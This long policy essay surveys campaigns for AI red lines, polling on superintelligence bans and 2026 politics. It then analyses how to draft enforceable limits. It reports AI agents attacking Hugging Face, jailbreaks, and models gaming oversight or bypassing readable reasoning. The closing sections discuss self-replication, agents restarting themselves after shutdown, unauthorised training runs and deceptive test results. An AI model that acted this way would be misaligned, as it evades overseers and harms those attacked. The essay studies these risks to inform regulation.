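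Publicly supporting a campaign also takes less commitment than supporting a law. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Seventy is a lot for a demand this drastic, but well short of the 125 who back ControlAI. Some supporters may have missed the letter. Others may have wanted something milder, since The Guardian's headline on the campaign in December 2025 described a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, not to prohibit them.

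Lobbying has better evidence than the other routes in one respect, because some of its results came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. ControlAI had scores of British supporters by the end of 2025, and its Canadian statement became public in June 2026. The attack cannot explain that early support, though it may explain much of what followed. By September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that dozens of American lawmakers from both parties were promoting new rules for AI models. The campaigns had spent years preparing for such a moment, but nobody can say how many of those lawmakers would have acted without them.

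### Creators and protesters

Team Human tries to reach legislators through the audiences of online creators. Its two-sentence statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Anyone can sign, and the organisers can use a signatory's postcode to send the signature to that person's district representative. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, has pledged to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

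The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, according to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*. About a quarter of those belong to Mark Rober, who makes science videos, and the next largest channel is the animated science series Kurzgesagt. The figure measures reach rather than support. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, and subscribing to one does not mean agreeing with its owner about AI. Several of the big channels also make videos for children, who cannot vote.

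The creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines cited the AI agents that hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and worried about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight AI-generated misinformation. A slowdown would probably reduce the environmental harm from new data centres, but it would do little about misinformation, because existing models can already produce as much of it as anyone wants.

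PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, is the best-known protest group. It wants governments to agree by treaty to pause the training of the most capable general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Protesters mainly reach politicians through news coverage, but PauseAI also signed the Global Call and the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of its safety tests. Stop AI, an American group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban.

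### Three different requests

The campaigns often appear together and share supporters, but they are asking for different things.

| Campaign | Target | Duration | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | AI uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | Permanent | Governments, by international agreement |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it will be safe and the public accepts it | Not specified |
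| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Superintelligence, and AI that can copy or improve itself or resist shutdown | Two lifting conditions for superintelligence, none for the rest | Independent reviewers for some systems, otherwise not specified |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | No end stated | Governments everywhere |
| Team Human | The speed of AI development | Long enough to work out how to stay in control | Governments, by international agreement |
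| PauseAI | Training of the most capable general models | Until developers can build them safely and under democratic control | Governments, by treaty |

A company that trained a larger model every month would violate a global slowdown from the start, but it would comply with a ban on superintelligence until it built one. If a second company took twenty years to build superintelligence, it could respect the slowdown throughout and break only the ban. Either company could still comply with most of the red lines that the Global Call gives as examples, by keeping its models away from nuclear weapons and making its chatbots disclose that they are machines.

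A campaign can ask for a slowdown now and a prohibition later. Team Human's organisers do this on their website, where they "demand one thing", a slowdown, and then join the call for no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. The two demands are compatible, but the difference between them will matter if a government offers only the slowdown. Amodei and Altman already accept some slowing down. If Washington and Beijing agreed to pace development for two years, Team Human could reasonably claim success, while ControlAI would have obtained nothing it asked for.

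The campaigners differ even on recursive self-improvement, which most of them fear. Under the Global Call's example, a company could let AI develop its successor if a human explicitly authorised it. The Declaration forbids anyone to design AI that can improve itself autonomously, and sets no condition for lifting this ban. In September 2026 the Global Call's organisers asked governments to limit self-improvement until it can be done safely. In the same week Aguirre called for an outright halt. The Future of Life Institute has endorsed all of these positions except the first.

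### What vagueness buys

Campaigners have good reasons to avoid detail at the start. Bannon and Nader would never have agreed on a training threshold, and a petition that included one would have lost signatories who wanted it higher or lower. Diplomats also need room to negotiate. The Global Call's organisers cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments negotiated it under a convention they had signed two years earlier, which committed them to cooperate on the problem but set no limits on any chemical.

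A limit on AI is harder to specify than the limits in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators knew which chemicals they were dealing with and could count the tonnes that factories produced. Superintelligence has no agreed test, and the campaigns define it differently, so leaving the details of a limit for later would leave most of the problem unsolved.

A vague demand is easy to grant without doing anything. Any government can declare that AI must stay under human control, and even the companies racing to build AGI agree. Campaigners then have to explain to the public why a government that seems to have said yes has not yet acted. Their allies may also fall out once somebody drafts the text, as Sanders and Bannon showed.

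A specific statement can still attract broad support, though. The superintelligence statement demands a prohibition and sets conditions for lifting it, so it is more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction, but it attracted a wider range of people.

Vague demands were more useful when few politicians had heard of the subject. Now that politicians are writing bills, they need specific wording, and some of the campaigners have become more precise. Aguirre wants every country to require licences before a system is developed and again before it is released, and to make companies guarantee that it is safe and controllable. He also wants executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and companies that fail basic safety requirements to be barred from a country's market. A single country could do most of this without waiting for a treaty. But he also wants a halt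 to "the most dangerous capabilities" and names only self-improvement, so legislators would still have to decide which others to include.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call's organisers gave governments fifteen months, until the end of 2026, to reach an enforceable agreement, but under their own plan negotiations would only be starting by then. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a list of clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

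The organisers made progress on the agenda, meeting diplomats from more than twenty countries and holding six workshops in six months. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. People can agree that these dangers matter without agreeing on what to forbid. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

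On 24 September, a year after the launch, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society reviewed the campaign's progress in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They recalled the deadline but did not extend it or claim that governments would meet it. They welcomed a declaration by more than 27 heads of state and government that AI must remain under human control, and asked those governments to open negotiations "now" on common thresholds and an authority to verify them. So the talks that were supposed to finish in 2026 had not yet begun. The organisers also made their demands more specific by prioritising limits on AI self-improvement and proposing that governments turn companies' self-imposed limits into a common threshold with independent checks.

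Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. Even the Global Call's easier examples are proving difficult to agree on. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed only to keep talking, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

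## What the public thinks and what has moved it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities tell pollsters that nobody should build superintelligence yet. But most people prefer strict safety rules to a ban when pollsters offer both, and in early summer 2026 very few voters ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Opinion about limits has changed less than the politics has, so it is hard to credit the campaigns with persuading the public.

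### How many people want a limit

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Its best-known result is that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

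The 64% combines two different views. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the public affairs firm that ran the survey, 30% of adults wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI. That leaves about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. The survey also asked about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals and is close to the usual meaning of AGI. For this, 17% wanted nobody ever to develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until it was safe and controllable. Only a minority therefore supported a permanent red line in either case, though support was much higher for one on superhuman AI.

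Respondents had read a definition of each technology and weighed reasons for and against it. This is sensible, since many people have never thought about superintelligence, but the definition of superhuman AI was not quite neutral. It included the claim that many AI researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents. The sponsor was also about to launch a petition for a ban.

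Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The firm's earlier poll found 64% opposed, but it asked a different question and sampled a different group, so the drop does not show that opposition has softened.

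The best recent poll from an organisation with no stake in the argument is by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than a panel of volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

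CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it. Eight days earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported much stronger support for the most drastic bill in Congress, which combines a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. A single figure for the whole bill does not show how many people want each part.

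Wanting a slowdown does not mean being hostile to AI, either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits. In a web survey of 6,594 people in March 2026 by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast, but slightly more people were optimistic about its future (44%) than pessimistic (41%).

British opinion looked similar in January 2025, when YouGov polled 2,344 adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and a larger share, 87%, favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

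### What people choose when they have alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on wording. The institute, an American group that polls voters on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 through online panels of volunteers, asking them to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
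|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards 66%, ban 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation. The institute concluded that this support was "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

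The ban in these questions would have applied to systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe, so adding "until proven safe" does not by itself make a ban popular. Yet in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed.

Part of the gap between 21% and 82% probably comes from the question format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. But the two questions also described different bans. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would take effect at once and could stop a chatbot due out next month, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave room for further progress. Campaigners can fairly object that the 21% measures support for a stricter ban than most of them want.

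Supporters of a ban can also object that the mandatory standards offered as the alternative included safeguards to prevent AI from evading human control. A voter who takes that description at face value has no reason to want a ban as well. Supporters of a ban say nobody knows how to build such safeguards, so the question assumed their main argument was wrong. The result still shows that they have to win that argument before most voters will choose a prohibition over regulation.

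The institute found the same pattern with local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose a ban, but 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative included safeguards. A split-sample experiment, which gives each version to a different, randomly chosen part of the sample, would be a stronger test, because people who see both versions may adjust their second answer to fit their first.

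Giving people more detail does not always reduce their support for slowing AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In a more detailed version of the question, 72% still preferred slowing down, but 15% preferred speeding up. The extra detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favor speeding up, while few who already had a view changed it.

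Medical benefits are the most popular argument for building expert-level AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it. But 57% wanted nobody to develop it yet, or ever, so many people must have accepted the medical argument and still preferred to wait. Only 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, perhaps partly because some respondents did not want to end death.

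Sixty percent called competition with other countries a good reason for expert-level AI, far fewer than said the same of medicine. For superhuman AI, 59% called competition a good reason, about as many as said so of medicine. These ratings do not show how many supporters of a ban would abandon it if they thought China would carry on. To find that out, a pollster would have to mention China to one random half of a sample and not to the other. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that far more Americans expected AI to harm the country's ability to compete with China than to help it.

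### How much voters care

A politician also needs to know whether an opinion will affect anyone's vote. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues.

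A quarter of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two priorities. About 2% expected extinction and did rank AI that high, which is roughly 7% of everyone who thought extinction likely. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than the average voter to treat AI as a priority.

They may still have cared, despite the headline. Some may have doubted that any politician could do anything about the danger, which would be the resignation Harris complains of. Others may have said "likely" to a pollster without believing it enough to act on it. If the second explanation is right, campaigns that only make the danger more vivid will produce more worried answers but few extra votes.

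In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. The survey came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before AI dominated the news in September. AI has since become more important to politicians, but the same question would have to be asked again after September to tell whether it has also become more important to ordinary voters.

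By then, the public did not clearly favor either party on AI. In late September, an AP-NORC poll found that 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The first party to take up an issue like this can win votes if enough people care about it.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the change in opinion about the speed of AI development seems to have come before the events of summer 2026. Three polls asked whether AI was developing too fast. The share of undecided respondents differed greatly between them, so the last column gives the share saying "too fast" among those who expressed a view.

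| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | 64% | 25% | 8% | About 3% | 66% |

The apparent seven-point rise between March and September 2026 disappears in the last column. The pollsters used different samples and wordings, which could hide a small real change, but a large one would be hard to miss.

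Opposition to superintelligence is not new either. By March 2025, PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* had described a survey in which 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. The later figures of 64% and 58% came from different questions, but they don't suggest a surge. General worry about AI was also steady in the first half of 2026. In January, the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) found that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned than excited, and 19% were more excited than concerned. The institute's national figures in June were 56% and 18%.

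Two other attitudes did change a lot. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of people opposed to a new data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer 2026 surveys, the largest shift on any AI question it had measured. Protesters had rallied against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

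Anger about data centres and fear of AGI seem to come from different people. Opposition to local data centres was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and fell to 57% among those aged 65 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, however, concern about AI itself rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among the oldest group. Data centres were also about as unpopular with heavy users of AI as with people who never used it. A red line on superintelligence would not help someone who objects to a nearby data centre unless it also reduced the demand for data centres.

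Job fears are a more promising source of support for a limit, because AI that matches people at most tasks could replace them at most jobs. In spring 2026, 41% of employed Americans said they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). But existing models can displace workers, and a ban on superintelligence would leave those models in use, so an accountant worried about their job has as much reason to ask for retraining or a tax as for a red line.

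The timing of the Annenberg surveys also allows a rough check on the effect of the spring campaigns. The first survey ended on 20 March, a week before *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas, and the second began in mid-June. The share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. The film may have influenced its viewers, but it did not visibly shift national opinion, and so few people saw it in cinemas that it could hardly have done so.

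Experiments are better than the timing of opinion shifts at showing whether a message changes minds. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published experiments in which people read news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The results support the campaigners' belief that warnings work and count against the charge that they distract people. But a reaction measured just after someone reads a headline is weak evidence of how they will feel or vote months later.

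### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He objected to unsafe development practices and said that people underestimated what the technology could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He also accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

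Hubinger's reply made the warning hard to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the warning's audience at 100 million people, far more than the campaigns had reached with any single message. If that figure came from X's view counter, it includes repeat views.

The polls cannot show how many minds Coxon changed, because CBS News, AP-NORC and Bryson Gillette all published or carried out their autumn polls after the resignation, and none has a matching poll from the week before. The comparison with March suggests that the resignation, the July attack and the campaigns together did little to raise the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. They could still have made people care more or hold their existing opinions more firmly, which a question about speed would not measure.

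Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described legislators begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI, and suddenly realising that there were "points to be won by cracking down". Four days after Coxon's posts, the heads of the leading companies called for pacing AI development. The investor and former Trump official David Sacks suspected that their call was an "election-season psyop" (psychological operation) unless the companies slowed down without waiting for the government.

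These events came close together, but several causes were at work. Sanders was pushing for a ban before Coxon resigned, data centres had been unpopular for months, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. I would be claiming too much if I credited any one of them.

The most likely explanation is that politicians changed more than voters did. Most voters had wanted limits for at least a year, and the events of September gave politicians a reason to notice just before an election. That would fit Harris's idea of common knowledge better than the idea that campaigners persuaded the public, but the only evidence for this explanation is the timing.

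### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI money played a large part. Super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats to promote AI or its regulation. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) divides these groups into two camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Neither camp campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, so voters were choosing between lighter and heavier regulation.

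Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a New York House seat in June. Bores is a member of the state assembly and co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

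After that, the industry's network became cautious. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which tracked the spending for The Intercept, described super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays The Intercept's finding that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

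The network's largest spending on a competitive race went to a losing candidate. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7% (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

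Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. In Florida's 25th District, its Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, while Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First outspent its rival in both New York and Florida and lost both times.

In the industry, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Others counted wins instead, but White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* how little such counts can mean. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White concluded that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had been spent on the losing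 side.

The election results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races lost, but that would be expected in a bad year for Republicans whatever voters thought of AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, and Andrews's nickname for her opponent suggests that at least one candidate thought it would. The ballot measures are more direct evidence, but they were about data centres, and no American has yet been able to vote on a ban on superintelligence.

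## What a red line has to specify

Most voters who tell pollsters they want a limit on AI have never had to say where it should be. Anyone drafting a law must decide that, and must first choose what kind of thing to forbid, because a rule can block the same danger at several points.

### Four places to put a limit

If the danger is that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, a use limit would make that use a crime. This may deter a laboratory with something to lose, but the capable model still exists, and another law is unlikely to deter a terrorist who gets hold of it. Use limits work better against institutions that a court can reach. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights group, wants use limits on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. It argues that human rights law already restricts practices that can't be shown to be necessary, proportionate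 and lawful, and that red lines apply the same logic to AI.

A behaviour limit would require the model to refuse any request for help with the weapon, whoever asked. It would also cover harm that no person intended, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says developers should build systems that cannot cross the line even on instruction, much as engineers build reactors that do not melt down. But users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and a model that refuses to share knowledge still has it.

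Anyone drafting limits on a model's behaviour also has to foresee that behaviour. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) points out that a rule against explaining how to make illegal drugs needs a separate version for every dangerous output, phrasing and context, so regulators keep adding lines after something has gone wrong. It proposes drawing lines around the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs instead. That requires a reliable way to see how a model reasons. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as models learn to game oversight or bypass readable reasoning.

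A capability limit would forbid anyone from having a model that could guide a novice through making the weapon, even if the model always refused. Nobody could steal or jailbreak the model, because it would not exist. However, developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it after training, so they might have to build a model to learn whether it is forbidden. Much of the same knowledge is useful for making vaccines. The international debate on red lines focuses on capabilities and on requiring developers to show, before release, that a model lacks the dangerous ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that this approach fits poorly with how those governments regulate AI, so many would probably need new rules.

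A development limit would stop the work before the model existed, for example by forbidding training runs above a set size. Nobody would have to wait for a test result, but the rule would also stop a very large model meant for forecasting the weather. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts discussed red lines. One proposal was a broader development limit, an outright ban on "online learning", in which a model keeps updating itself while people use it. The ban was meant to keep AI from changing faster than people can monitor it. Taken literally, it would also cover a spam filter that learns from each message its users report.

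The choice matters most to people who fear that AI will escape human control. A use limit does nothing about a model that acts on its own. A behaviour limit works only if developers can keep the model within it, which these people doubt. They therefore ask for limits on capability or development, even though such limits would also stop harmless work.

### What makes a good line

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article from March 2025 by members of its council on the future of AI, sets out three criteria for a red line on AI behaviour:

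1. Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
2. Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and plainly breaks the norms of society.
3. Universality: the line applies in every context, place and period.

The contributors, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also wanted compliance to be difficult enough that a developer would need more than a filter on the system's output. They hoped the lines would push companies towards better safety engineering.

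They then listed nine candidates, without advocating any, and admitted that several fail the criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, and countries disagree about which groups a ban on discrimination should protect. The article does not list the ban on physical attacks among the failures, but it includes a possible exception for authorised military uses, so that line is not universal either.

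The clearest candidates for red lines address less serious dangers. A rule that AI must not pose as a human is fairly easy to check, because a chatbot either discloses that it is a machine or it doesn't, but few people worry much about this. Campaigners consider superintelligence the worst danger, but there is no agreed test for it.

Drafters can reduce vagueness but not remove it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends identifying what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. It applies this method to power-seeking by AI, and suggests forbidding actions that give a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An AI agent that installed a faster database for its owner might meet that definition, so the grey area is still wide. Self-replication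 should be easier to define, according to the article, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

### The Beijing statement

The best-known attempt to draw such lines came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, and reports that the Chinese officials who met them on the second day were enthusiastic. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

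1. Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and assist. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons assistance: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
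4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The line on deception protects the other four, since a test is worthless if the system can reliably fake the result.

The line on power seeking limits what a system does, while the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception limit what it is able to do. Limits on ability are much stricter, because a system could cross the cyberattack line without attacking anyone. OpenAI's agents did little damage when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but agents that can break into a company's computers unaided could probably also cause serious losses, so developers may already have crossed the cyberattack line.

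The words "able to" are easy to leave out of a red line. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the line on copying once with them and once without. Dropping them changes the line from a ban on a type of system to a ban on an act.

The scientists left most of the definitions for later, but they proposed some ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Developers could sell to the world market only if an international audit found that their country's domestic rules met global standards. They would also have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists wanted all this in place before there was a meaningful risk of a breach.

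Two years later, at their fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, they were preparing for the red line to be crossed. They warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on frontier models.

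### The seven parts of a rule

An inspector could not enforce any of the Beijing red lines as written. An enforceable rule has to specify seven things, and the red line on copying specifies only some of them.

| Part | What the drafter must settle | The Beijing line on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Which people or organisations must comply | Names AI systems, not people |
| What is forbidden | Which act, ability or activity | Being able to copy or improve itself, or to create a similar or better system |
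| How to measure it | What evidence would show a breach | Left for later |
| Threshold | How much is too much | None, so a single copy counts |
| Who decides | Who gives permission, and who rules on a breach | An unspecified human gives permission |
| What happens on breach | Penalties and emergency measures | No penalty for a particular breach |
| Lifting condition | When the rule ends | None |

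More recent proposals also have gaps. In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he wanted shared safety requirements backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations. That partly answers who decides, but The Rundown AI noted that he gave no numerical trigger, duration or enforcement arrangement.

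Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that in November Pachocki proposed perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower score means a better model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives the scores OpenAI published on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models have scored below 0.8, where Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear.

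A metric lets developers write a threshold as a number, but they still have to choose the number. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by 0.08, so an error of 0.05 in the threshold would be more than half the difference between those two generations. All developers would also have to score their models on the same unseen text for the numbers to be comparable.

### Turning one sentence into a rule

The first half of the Beijing red line, narrowed to an act, prohibits any AI system from copying itself without explicit human approval. This is supposed to be one of the easy cases.

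A court cannot fine an AI system, so the rule has to bind people. The developer may have no control over a model that customers have downloaded and run on their own machines. The company that owns the machines may know more than the developer about where the model is running, but less about what it can do. Binding only one of them would leave a gap, so the rule should probably cover anyone who develops, hosts or runs a frontier model.

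Deciding what to forbid is harder, because copying is a normal part of running AI. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it runs when a computer loads the file into memory. A company with millions of users runs many copies at once, and scheduling software starts more when traffic rises. Hardly anyone would forbid this, and the company could barely offer a service if each new copy needed a signature. At the other extreme, a model might send its weights to a stranger's computer and start running there, which hardly anyone would permit.

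Many cases fall in between. An AI agent may start several copies of its own model to share a task. An agent told to back up a server may copy its own weights along with everything else. Another may schedule itself to restart after an engineer shuts it down. An agent might also train a new model on its own answers, which isn't literally copying, but the Beijing scientists would count it if the new model were as capable as the old one.

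One solution is to forbid copying only beyond an approved set of machines. This would allow routine scaling on the company's own servers, the helpers and most backups, but it would also allow a swarm of agents that can attack computers across the internet from those servers. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, also worry about AI agents starting unauthorised runs on the developer's own machines. So the rule needs to cap the number of copies inside the approved set, and it should not treat a new training run as routine scaling.

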